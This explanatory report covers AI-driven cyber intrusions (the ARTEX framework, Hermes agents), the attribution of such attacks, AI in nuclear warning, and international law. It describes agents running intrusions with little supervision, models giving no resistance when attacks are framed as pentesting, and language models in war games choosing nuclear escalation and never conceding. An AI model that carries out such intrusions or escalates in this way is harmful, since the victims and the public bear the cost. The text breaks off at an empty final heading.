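ARTEX is an open-source program for penetration testing, which means attacking a network with its owner's permission to find its weak points. A developer using the name Autumn-27 published it in July 2026. The user has to connect an AI model, and a group of agents then carries out the intrusion, from the first scan to copying the data.

Attackers adopted ARTEX almost immediately. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) describes an FBI alert of 13 November, according to which malicious campaigns had begun by August. In some of them, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The FBI found that attackers mostly connected ARTEX to Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, which are capable and cheap and showed no observable safeguards when the user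 presented the work as penetration testing.

The alert describes two very different operations. In one, attackers who wanted money stole personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In the other, attackers took over parts of a cloud backup service run by the American company ConnectWise and used the service's trusted position to try to enter customers' systems.

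Microsoft attributes the ConnectWise attack to a group it calls Storm-0940 and considers aligned with the Chinese state. The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026) quotes ConnectWise as saying that a China-aligned group "appears" to be responsible, based partly on what Microsoft had told it, so the two statements are not independent. Microsoft is in a good position to judge because the attackers were signing in to its cloud, but outsiders can't check most of its evidence. *Chinese-linked hackers compromise ConnectWise, target hundreds in global attack, Microsoft says* (2026) notes that Beijing regularly denies conducting or condoning such thefts.

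The size of the attack is easy to overstate. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) reports, citing the FBI, that the attackers gained access to more than 2,250 customer systems. Microsoft's post gives the same number for systems the group *attempted* to sign in to, and adds that most of its targeting failed. Infobae's *Hackers vinculados a China usaron un sistema de IA* (2026) reports that the security company Huntress, which noticed the intrusion before Microsoft explained it, confirmed unauthorised entry in 162 corporate accounts.

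A suspected state group and ordinary thieves both used ARTEX in the same autumn, so an investigator can't tell from traces of the tool which kind of attacker was there.

The FBI also says that ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations. The two cases are not strong evidence for this, though it may well be true. Storm-0940 has been active since 2021, and the alert's account of the Korean thefts, as reported, includes little about the thieves' skill. The evidence that the tool spread to many groups is stronger than the evidence that it lets beginners run complex operations.

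The usual response to a weaker opponent includes pressure on its suppliers and backers, but ARTEX offers very few targets for that pressure. The developer denied any part in the attacks and took the original down on 8 October, but copies and a commercial version stayed in circulation. By early November, researchers had counted more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) points out that this count doesn't show how many of the panels criminals used.

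### How much does sophistication say about the attacker?

How strongly sophistication suggests that a state is responsible depends on how much more common it is among states than among everyone else.

Suppose states carried out 100 of 1,000 intrusions and other attackers carried out 900. Before anyone examines the technique, there is a 10% chance that a state carried out any given intrusion. If 80% of the state intrusions are sophisticated but only 4% of the others are, a state intrusion is 20 times as likely as another to be sophisticated. If AI then raises the share for other attackers from 4% to 40%, a state intrusion is only twice as likely to be sophisticated.

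| | Ratio of 20 | Ratio of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated intrusions by states | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Sophisticated intrusions by others | 36 of 900 | 360 of 900 |
| Chance that a sophisticated intrusion came from a state | 80 of 116, about 69% | 80 of 440, about 18% |

The general rule is Bayes' theorem in its odds form, in which the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio. Odds of 1 to 9 become 20 to 9 in the first case and 2 to 9 in the second. States behave exactly as before in this example, but the clue loses most of its value because other attackers have caught up. An official who kept attributing every sophisticated intrusion to a state would go from being wrong about three times in ten to about four times in five.

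The real ratios are unknown, and these were chosen to make the effect visible. The effect could be larger if states use cheap public tools, as Microsoft believes Storm-0940 did, because their work would then look more like other attackers'. It could also be larger if AI increases the number of non-state attacks. If that number tripled to 2,700 while the ratio stayed at 2, the chance that a sophisticated intrusion came from a state would fall to about 7%.

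However, investigators rarely rely on technique alone. Suppose the intruder ignored the payment system and copied only the files of officials who work on military procurement, a choice that a state is ten times as likely to make as a criminal. If the two clues are independent, the probability that a state was responsible rises from 18% back up to 69%. Motive and choice of target may therefore become more useful as technique becomes less so, although this inference would fail if a criminal planned to sell the secrets to a government.

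"Sophisticated" is also too broad. It can mean that an attacker found an unknown flaw, stayed hidden for a year, or handled hundreds of targets at once. The Taiwan and ARTEX cases mostly concern the number of targets. So far, AI has made a large number of targets less reliable as a sign of a state attacker, more than it has long concealment, and the FBI describes ARTEX as noisy. An investigator who finds a quiet, year-long intrusion through an unknown flaw still has good reason to suspect a state first.

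AI agents can also create new evidence. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, could study one operator because his agent, following an instruction, opened a file server in his home directory and exposed his keys, scripts and target lists. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (2026) describes an operation in which a Hermes agent explored the ministry's network. The security firm Hunt.io found open directories from that operation in July 2026. Dream's archive in the Taiwan case was a similar find.

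Researchers can only write about the workspaces they find, and a careful intelligence service would leave none exposed. The public cases therefore don't show that agents usually reveal their operators. They may also make AI-enabled attackers look clumsier, and perhaps less often state-run, than they are.

### What strong states still have

Many officials expect AI to narrow the gap between strong and weak attackers. Brett Leatherman, a senior FBI cyber official, told GovCIO Media that AI allows "midtier actors to have nation-state-type capabilities". The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (2026) is more careful, saying that both state-sponsored groups and less sophisticated criminals could carry out large attacks with AI agents, which leaves open who would gain more.

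There is a good case that AI would help the stronger side more. A state with large data centres can run thousands of agents where a small group runs eight. If the leading AI companies are on its territory, it may also get their best models early and without the safeguards that criminals have to get around. Weak attackers mostly depend on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and these have generally trailed the best closed models by months. States also have stocks of undisclosed software flaws, spies who can get inside a building, and staff with years of experience in keeping access to a network undetected.

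Unit 42's case is slight evidence that that experience matters. The operator, whom the company places in Zhuhai, China, and considers an opportunist, gave a Hermes agent running on DeepSeek a hacking task in May 2026. The agent first looked at 84 installations of one program, found a single vulnerable version and failed to break in. It then chose a more widely used program on its own. It sampled about 100 of 25,209 exposed systems in China, probed roughly 40 and found three vulnerable versions, but again failed to break in.

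Working by hand, the same man stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. He also returned to a Malaysian government body over several days. He apparently preferred to do the work himself when he cared about a target.

Unit 42 emphasises that the agent failed narrowly and would have got in if a few of the target's settings had been less careful. The company sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in that reading, but the reading is reasonable. The agent still chose targets in minutes, which the company estimates would have taken hundreds of hours by hand. And one man's results in May are a poor guide to what agents can do later. The Taiwan campaign, also built partly on Hermes, succeeded two months afterwards.

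The advantage in computing power is not completely secure either. Amazon's decoy systems recorded an ARTEX campaign in October and November that stole access keys for commercial AI models and used them to run more searches. Amazon could not verify what the agents achieved elsewhere, according to IBTimes UK. A thief can get a lot of computing power this way but can't rely on it for a year-long operation, because the owner can cancel a key at any moment.

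How much a lag in models matters depends heavily on the target. Suppose the best closed model can find a certain kind of flaw today and open-weight models will be able to in six months. A bank that fixes its systems within a month will have closed the flaw before weaker attackers can find it, but a regional hospital that takes a year will still be exposed. A strong state with the closed model could have attacked either one before the fix, while a weak group relying on open-weight models can attack only the hospital.

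AI could therefore narrow the gap between strong and weak attackers when targets are badly defended, while leaving strong attackers well ahead against good defences. Many hospitals, water companies and town halls are badly defended, so this would still be a large change for the people who depend on them.

Not knowing who the attacker is also limits which parts of the usual response officials can use immediately. A hospital can fix an exposed interface without knowing who is trying to get in, but officials can't put pressure on the attacker's funds and backers until someone identifies the attacker. If the attacker is a major power, measures meant for a weaker side will probably achieve very little.

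## How do AI and cyber operations enter nuclear risk?

Several of the states that officials most often suspect of serious cyber operations also have nuclear weapons. A network break-in or drone attack by such a state involves no warhead, so it is not nuclear by weapon. But the nuclear category also covers situations in which a party *may* use a nuclear weapon, and software can make such a situation more likely by changing what leaders believe. For instance, they might wrongly think that missiles are on their way, or that their own missiles won't survive another day.

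In most plausible cases, people still stand between the software and a launch. In the United States, only the president can order a nuclear strike, and officers have to pass on the order and carry it out. The danger therefore depends largely on what the software leads these people to believe and how long they have to check it.

### Software that reports an attack

Early-warning satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, and radars pick up the missile later in its flight. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one launched from a submarine near the coast can take much less. A president who wanted to launch the country's land-based missiles before incoming warheads hit them would have only minutes to decide.

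AI could classify the sensor data or summarise it for commanders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the Pentagon's 2022 strategy for Joint All-Domain Command and Control, which aims to connect sensors and commanders across the armed services. AI matters most in the part called "make sense", where it sorts and analyses information so that commanders can decide faster. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications into the same project. AI-processed information could therefore reach the people who advise the president on a launch, though the strategy doesn't give a model the power to launch anything.

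A false alarm leads to a nuclear strike only if duty officers accept it, the leader believes it before another sensor contradicts it, and the leader then prefers launching to waiting. People have stopped false alarms at these points before. In November 1979 American screens showed a large Soviet attack because a training scenario had entered the live warning system, and officers found that the satellites and radars had detected no attack. In September 1983 Soviet satellites falsely indicated that five American missiles had been launched. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles.

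A hypothetical example shows why such doubt is reasonable. Suppose that in a serious crisis, a real attack is under way during 1 in 1,000 of the software's assessments. The software detects 99% of real attacks and wrongly reports an attack in 1% of the other assessments. Out of 100,000 assessments, the 100 made during a real attack would produce 99 alarms, and the other 99,900 would produce 999 false alarms. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, would be real.

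Because attacks are rare, the system has far more opportunities to raise a false alarm than a true one. An alarm is therefore much less than 99% likely to be right, though an official who hears that the system "catches 99% of attacks" may assume that the two figures are the same.

| Assumption changed | Chance that an alarm means a real attack |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| The software detects 99.9% of attacks | 9% |
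| The false-alarm rate falls to 0.1% | 50% |
| An attack is under way on 1 in 10 occasions | 92% |
| A second, independent system with the same error rates also reports an attack | 91% |

A lower false-alarm rate makes a large difference here, but better detection makes almost none. A leader's starting estimate of how likely war is matters just as much as the false-alarm rate. A leader who already thinks war is likely has good reason to take an alarm more seriously, so a mistaken intelligence report can make a later false alarm more convincing.

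The second system helps only if it makes different mistakes. Two programs trained on the same simulated attacks might both mistake an odd reflection of sunlight for a missile. If the second always repeated the first one's errors, its agreement would leave the chance of a real attack at 9%. An intruder who fed the same false data to both systems could have a similar effect.

The detection rate would be especially hard to estimate in practice. Nobody has recorded a large nuclear attack, so engineers would have to train and test the software on simulated ones. A 99% detection rate in those tests might not hold in a real attack that differed from the simulations.

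### Hunting for submarines and mobile missiles

Second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack, depends mostly on weapons that an attacker can't find, such as missiles on submarines at sea and on mobile launchers on land. AI could help an attacker search satellite images, radar returns and underwater recordings for these submarines and launchers much faster than human analysts can.

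To act on this, the attacker would need software that can find the launchers, weapons that arrive before the launchers move, and a leader who believes that almost none will survive. The last condition is very hard to meet. Suppose a country has 50 mobile launchers and the attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all 50 is about 0.5%. If AI raises the chance for each launcher to 99%, the chance of destroying all 50 rises to about 60%. That still leaves about a 40% chance that at least one launcher survives, and one missile can destroy a city.

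The attacker also couldn't be sure of the 99% figure. A decoy that fools the software once may fool it many times, so the errors would not be independent. In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircraft carried out roughly 1,500 strikes against Iraq's Scud missiles and their launchers. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, which the US Air Force commissioned, found no indisputable proof that the strikes destroyed any mobile launchers. Sensors have improved greatly since then, but so have decoys, and a nuclear attacker would get no practice run.

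The more likely danger is how a government might react if it thinks an opponent's software is making its launchers easier to find. It can disperse them, put them on higher alert or let lower-ranking commanders fire them. It can also plan to launch as soon as it receives a warning, which makes every false alarm more dangerous. A government might take these steps even if the software doesn't work well.

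A government can also build more missiles, and those with smaller arsenals have the most reason to do so. BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) cites a Pentagon estimate of 500 operational Chinese warheads, compared with about 1,700 deployed by each of the United States and Russia. The Pentagon expected China to have more than 1,000 by 2030. AI probably doesn't explain much of that growth, since China has other reasons to expand its forces, including American missile defences.

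Fear of future AI could work in the same way. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists preventive war among the risks of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans in every cognitive field. A state that expects its rival's AGI to bring complete military dominance has a reason to attack before the rival finishes building it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner would gain complete dominance, but a government could start a war over a mistaken prediction.

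### Break-ins on shared systems

James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described another route in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018). "Entanglement" partly means using the same systems for conventional and nuclear purposes. American satellites that warn of a nuclear attack also detect conventional missiles, and some communications satellites carry orders to both conventional and nuclear forces. An opponent who attacked such a satellite to win a conventional battle would also damage the nuclear system, and Washington might see the attack as preparation for a nuclear strike.

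A cyber intruder who only wants to read messages needs much the same access as one who wants to block them. A government that finds malicious code on a network carrying nuclear orders may therefore be unable to tell quickly whether the code is there for spying or sabotage, and it has to consider that it may not have found every copy. The break-in can contribute to a nuclear decision only if the government notices it, connects it with the nuclear mission, suspects sabotage and concludes that waiting is more dangerous than acting.

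The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review said that the United States might consider a nuclear response to significant non-nuclear attacks on its nuclear forces, their command and control, or their warning systems. This was presumably meant to discourage such attacks, but it can work only if the attacker knows which systems to avoid.

AI agents make that harder. An agent mapping a military supply network might use a stolen password to enter a system that also carries nuclear orders, and the system might show no sign of this. The agents in the Taiwan campaign searched widely enough to scan a nuclear safety agency. Taiwan has no nuclear weapons, but an equally broad search would be much riskier in a country that does. Operators could give their agents a list of forbidden networks, but they would often not know what to put on it, because governments keep the layout of nuclear communications secret.

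The AI-enabled intrusions described so far reached ministries, banks and a backup service, not nuclear command systems. But the entanglement of nuclear and conventional systems gives officials a reason to treat some cyber operations as a nuclear matter before anyone has threatened to use a nuclear weapon. The most useful precaution is probably to separate the two kinds of network in peacetime, though this is expensive, and armed forces share systems largely to save money.

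### Language models in simulated crises

A language model could also influence a nuclear decision by advising the people who make it. For that to happen, someone on a leader's staff would have to ask the model, include its answer in a briefing and persuade a leader who is also listening to generals, diplomats and allies. Experiments with simulated crises test only the model's answer, not whether it would reach or persuade a leader.

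Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published the best-known early experiment in 2024. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), a single model played eight invented countries in each game for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to a nuclear attack. Rivera's team tested GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2 in three scenarios, and ran each set-up ten times. All five models escalated early in the games, sometimes suddenly. GPT-4-Base, the only one not trained on human feedback, escalated the most. Fujimoto and Benz add that peaceful actions were more common than escalation, and that violent and nuclear actions were rare. These models are long out of date, so the experiment now matters mainly for the later work that built on it.

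Elbaum and Panter reused the design to see whether an ordinary user could reduce the escalation. They chose Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, because they expected it to be hard to restrain. They ran the neutral scenario ten times for each change and scored every action from −2 (a step towards peace) to 60 (a nuclear attack).

With the default settings, the average escalation score was 6.37. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, reduced the score by 48%. Asking the model to consider ways to de-escalate before acting reduced it by 57%, to 2.76, and eliminated nuclear actions. These were already rare with the default settings, at a reported average of 0.08 per country per game, or about six across the ten games.

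Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results support only the narrower claim that a user who wants less escalation can get it from this model in this game. They did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a model that gave in to every demand would have received a very low escalation score. If fewer than 50 added words can more than halve that score, whoever writes the prompt has a lot of influence over the advice, and a hawkish aide could write a prompt that encourages escalation.

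*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models in longer crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played one game against itself. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side that made the move knew it was an accident.

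Claude used tactical nuclear weapons or escalated further in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule escalated a lesser nuclear action. No model picked any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. Threats usually failed, since opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear-level actions.

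GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. In games without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75%. Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario, because each deadline belonged to a particular story. Still, a tester who had only seen GPT-5.2 in games without a deadline would have thought it very cautious, and a real crisis is likely to have one.

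The game's rules may partly explain the models' refusal to concede. Every game ended with a winner and a loser, so a concession brought a model closer to losing. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to remove missiles from Turkey, and both governments could present the outcome as acceptable. Players have little reason to look for such a deal in a game that always has one winner.

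Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) got less escalatory answers in a much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, written by international relations experts. They varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time, but nuclear threats made up 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

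These results are closer to Payne's than they look. Jensen's team asked for a single decision, while Payne's games lasted almost 16 turns on average. If a model had a 2% chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn, it would do so at least once in about 28% of 16-turn games. That is well below the 64% to 86% Payne found, so the competitive setting or the built-up hostility probably mattered too.

The models in Jensen's study were also inconsistent. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% of the prompts a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An aide who asked only once would not see this variation. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of cases when they advised North Korea and in 10% when they advised the United States, although this may partly reflect real differences in the two countries'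 policies. Jensen and colleagues also mention Touchent's finding that some models recommend nuclear strikes far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

These experiments don't give the probability that a real leader would use nuclear weapons. Neither Payne nor Jensen's team had people answer the same questions, so the figures don't show whether the models are more aggressive than human advisers. An earlier comparison by Max Lamparth and colleagues, which Payne cites, found models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The experiments are more useful for showing how a model's advice can go wrong. A ministry that wants to use such a model should at least ask it each question several times, test it under a deadline and check whether small changes in wording change its answer.

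### The stability-instability paradox

The political scientist Glenn Snyder argued in the 1960s that nuclear weapons can make small conflicts more likely while making all-out war less likely. If two states can both retaliate after a nuclear attack, neither has much to gain from starting a nuclear war. Each may then feel freer to launch a border raid or a limited conventional war, because it expects the other to stop well short of nuclear use. Scholars call this the stability-instability paradox.

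Johnson (2024), in *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare*, contrasts two readings of the paradox. In the "red-line" reading, which he considers dominant, the fear of nuclear war firmly limits escalation, so a small conflict has a negligible chance of becoming nuclear. In the "brinkmanship" reading, states start or continue small conflicts partly because these might get out of control. Each side accepts some of that risk, hoping the other will give in first.

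Johnson favours the brinkmanship reading and argues that AI makes the red-line view even less safe, because AI-enabled weapons make fighting faster and more complex and so leave people with less control over what happens next. He illustrates this with two fictional crises between the United States and China over Taiwan that end in nuclear use. He says the stories are meant to test assumptions, not to predict. They can show that a sequence of events is possible, but they are very weak evidence of how likely it is.

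Real cases don't show which reading is right either. In May 2025 India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, fought for four days with aircraft, missiles and drones before accepting a ceasefire. The conflict stayed conventional, which supporters of the red-line reading can cite as evidence, but those who favor the brinkmanship reading can reply that both governments gambled and were lucky.

AI could affect the paradox in two ways. It could make retaliatory forces easier to find, which would weaken the mutual deterrence that discourages all-out war. It could also make raids and intrusions cheaper, which would probably lead to more small conflicts. Suppose each small conflict between two nuclear powers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning nuclear. The yearly risk is about 0.5% with five such conflicts a year but almost 5% with 50, even though each conflict is no more dangerous. The red-line reading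 is reassuring only if the chance per conflict is practically zero.

### Better warning and reassurance

AI could also make nuclear war less likely by reducing false alarms. In the warning calculation, cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% raised the chance that an alarm was real from 9% to 50%. Engineers have recordings of sunlight on clouds, research rockets and faulty computer chips, but none of a nuclear attack, so software might become better at dismissing harmless events than at recognising an attack.

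Faster analysis could also give a leader more time. If software saved three minutes, the president could use them to wait for radar to confirm the satellite warning. But armed forces would have to deliberately set aside that time, since they usually buy faster systems to act sooner.

Reassurance is harder because it uses much of the same information as targeting. If AI could analyse satellite images well enough to confirm that an opponent's mobile launchers were still in their garages, it could also help locate them for an attack. Yesterday's image can still calm fears about a secret mobilisation, but it is of little use for hitting a launcher that has since moved. Governments could therefore share older images, or their conclusions, without helping an attacker much.

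This would be particularly useful now because New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026. But AI can't replace everything inspectors did under such treaties. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of the earlier Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, although the two looked identical from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, which can't be done with image analysis.

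The case for AI-assisted warning is fairly strong if the software gives officers another reason to doubt an alarm and they keep their other evidence, but much weaker if governments use the software to replace those officers or give them less time to object.

### What governments have promised

According to the White House, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" in Lima in November 2024. BusinessLIVE reported that an official Chinese summary echoed the point, and that it was unclear whether further talks would follow. The statement was political, with no legal force and no means of checking compliance. It covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not software that warns of an attack, looks for submarines or drafts the options for that decision.

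The nearest thing to a successor is broader and vaguer. Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, two months after their governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as applying this first to "any military decisions" and then to any "major military operation". Only the first phrase would clearly cover a single drone strike. In that account, he neither repeated nor withdrew the nuclear wording of 2024.

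The Chinese version is even more general. According to the state news agency Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reported that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". That sentence comes from Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985.

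Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, as having said in some form that humans will remain in control of nuclear use. India repeated its position at the United Nations on 19 October 2026. Its delegate said that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons and acknowledged that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

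These states agree much less about rules that others write for them. The General Assembly's 2025 resolution on nuclear command covered communications systems as well as the launch decision. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it, according to the United Nations list of votes: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons made a similar appeal at their first review conference. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026).

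A state may even see an advantage in giving up some control. Payne cites survey experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz which suggest that an automated system can make a nuclear threat more credible, because the leader has less opportunity to back out. A government that believed this would want its opponents to know about the automation, so the system might not stay secret for long.

Less obvious breaches would be very hard to detect. Inspectors can measure neutrons from a missile, but no comparable instrument can show whether a president weighed a warning or just accepted what the software reported. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the Shenzhen understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. The two governments would also have to agree on how much human participation is enough. A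 president with two minutes to confirm a launch that software had recommended would be "involved" in the decision, but would have almost no chance to discover that the warning was false.

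## When does an AI-run cyber operation count as an attack in law?

In law, a state may use force in self-defence only if it faces an "armed attack", a narrower term than "cyberattack", which newspapers use for almost any break-in. Nearly every known cyber operation has fallen below that threshold, with or without AI. Lawyers mostly judge an operation by its consequences, so a damage report usually helps them more than an analysis of the software. They find it harder to judge operations that cause serious harm without breaking anything.

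### From espionage to armed attack

Espionage is the secret collection of information. Most countries punish foreign spies under their own criminal law, but international law has no general ban on peacetime espionage. A state that copies another's files does not necessarily break international law.

A breach of sovereignty is more serious. A state has authority over its territory and the equipment on it. Many governments hold that another state breaks the law by interfering there without permission, for example by disabling computers.

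A prohibited intervention also involves coercion over something a state is entitled to decide for itself. *Case studies on the application of international law in cyberspace*, a paper from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), gives the invented example of a foreign defence ministry that disables a tax office's systems to stop a tax reform. The government then has to postpone the reform indefinitely. Stealing a draft of the reform would not be coercive in this way.

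The United Nations Charter prohibits the use of force between states. A cyber operation can count as force if its consequences resemble those of a conventional military operation. In another of DFAT's examples, foreign armed forces destroy the servers at a military headquarters, which then can't communicate with its ships. The servers take months to replace.

On the usual view, an armed attack is an especially grave use of force. It gives the victim the right to use force in self-defence, alone or with allies.

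Each step affects what the victim may do. A state may always expel diplomats or take other unfriendly but lawful measures. If another state has broken international law, the victim may also take countermeasures that would otherwise be unlawful, such as suspending a treaty obligation, but these can't include force. A government that wants to hack back against a minor intrusion may therefore have to show that the intrusion broke international law.

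All of this applies to states. If a criminal gang breaks into a bank and no state is responsible, the break-in is a matter for the police.

### Scale and effects

The usual test for an armed attack comes from Nicaragua's case against the United States, which had armed and trained the Contra rebels. The United States claimed it was defending El Salvador, where it said Nicaragua was supplying rebels. In 1986 the International Court of Justice rejected that defence and held that supplying weapons to rebels was not in itself an armed attack. It held that sending armed bands across a border could be one if the "scale and effects" of their operation would have made it more than a frontier incident had regular troops carried it out.

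To apply the test to a cyber operation, a lawyer works out what harm it did, then asks what conventional operation would have done similar harm and how grave that operation would have been. If malicious code opens a dam's gates and 200 people drown, the closest comparison is bombing the dam. If the code locks the dam's billing system for a day, no bombing raid is comparable. The Court did not set a minimum number of deaths or a minimum cost, so lawyers can disagree about many cases between these two.

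The United States treats "use of force" and "armed attack" as covering the same acts, as Roscini (2026) notes in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*. In its view, a small use of force can therefore justify self-defence, although the response must still be necessary and proportionate.

Katie Johnston applies the test to AI in an article on the armed-attack threshold in International Law Studies' *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (2026). She argues that AI is a means of deciding to use force, or of informing the people who decide, and that the law on resorting to force doesn't depend on how a state reached its decision. In her view, the definition of an armed attack also has no mental element, such as fault or intention, though lawyers dispute this. By her reasoning, using AI can't by itself make an operation more or less grave.

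This seems right, because if an intrusion shuts down a hospital's ventilators and 40 patients die, the scale and effects are the same whether a person or an AI agent typed the commands. AI can still change the outcome by letting an attacker reach 50 hospitals instead of one, but the test already covers this, since the number of hospitals and deaths is part of the operation's scale and effects.

Lawyers and technical specialists discussed this question at a workshop in November 2025. The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026) reports that some participants thought AI changed cyber operations in degree but not in kind, so existing law was generally sufficient. Others replied that AI was developing too quickly for lawyers to be confident of that, and that the number of operations might soon exceed what states could defend against.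 The number of operations is a serious practical concern, but a state could be overwhelmed even if the law classified every operation clearly.

### Where states disagree

States agree least about sovereignty. In 2018 Britain's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said he could not derive a specific rule for cyber operations from the general principle of sovereignty. On his view, an intrusion that is neither coercive nor forcible does not break any rule of sovereignty. At the other extreme, the African Union's 2024 common position treats any unauthorised access by a state to computer systems on another state's territory as unlawful. Germany is in between. It accepts that sovereignty is a rule but does not count negligible effects as violations.

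Legal scholars also disagree about whether respect for sovereignty is itself a rule. Michael Schmitt and Liis Vihul argue that it is, and that a state can break it, while Gary Corn and Robert Taylor argue that it is a principle behind other rules and doesn't separately prohibit intrusions with fleeting or marginal effects. Margulies (2020) sets out both positions in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold* and declines to choose between them.

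The other large dispute is about operations that cause no physical damage. Suppose a state's agents freeze all card payments in a neighbouring country for a week. Nobody dies and every computer still works afterwards, but shops close and wages go unpaid.

In 2020, Israel's deputy attorney general described force in terms of expected physical damage, injury or death, and left operations without physical damage for further study. France said in 2019 that considerable economic damage could make a cyber operation an armed attack. The Netherlands did not rule out treating very serious economic harm as a use of force, but acknowledged that states did not agree on whether to call such an operation an armed attack. Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT) lists damage to a state's "functioning" among the relevant harms, and this could well cover damage to a payments system.

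The neighbour could therefore have a right of self-defence under the French view but not under a narrower one. AI may make this existing disagreement arise more often, because an agent with stolen passwords can disrupt a payments system more easily than it can blow up a power station.

### When an armed conflict begins

The legal test for an armed conflict between two states is separate from the test for an armed attack on one of them. The 1949 Geneva Conventions apply to declared war and to any other armed conflict between states that have joined them, even if one side denies that it is at war. In 1995 the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that an armed conflict exists whenever states resort to armed force against each other. The ICRC and many lawyers read this as a very low threshold that a brief exchange of fire across a border can meet.

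A clash can therefore be too minor to count as an armed attack and still start an international armed conflict. The threshold for self-defence is high to discourage states from going to war, while the threshold for armed conflict is low so that prisoners and civilians are protected as soon as the fighting starts.

A cyber operation that destroys equipment or kills people could probably start such a conflict on its own. It is much less clear whether one that only disrupts computers could. During a conflict, "attack" instead means an act of violence against the other side. The laws of war forbid directing attacks at civilians or civilian objects. Participants in the November 2025 workshop debated whether data is an "object". If it isn't, these core protections may not apply to deleting a town's civil records.

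Agents also raise the question of when a civilian stops taking part in hostilities. A civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities loses protection from attack while doing so. Suppose a civilian programmer launches an agent against an enemy army's supply network and goes home, and the agent works for another four days. Most people at the workshop thought that someone who no longer controls or oversees the tool has stopped taking part, like a person who has planted a roadside bomb and left. They made an exception for people whom the enemy can reasonably expect to take part again.

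### GTG-1002: espionage with little supervision

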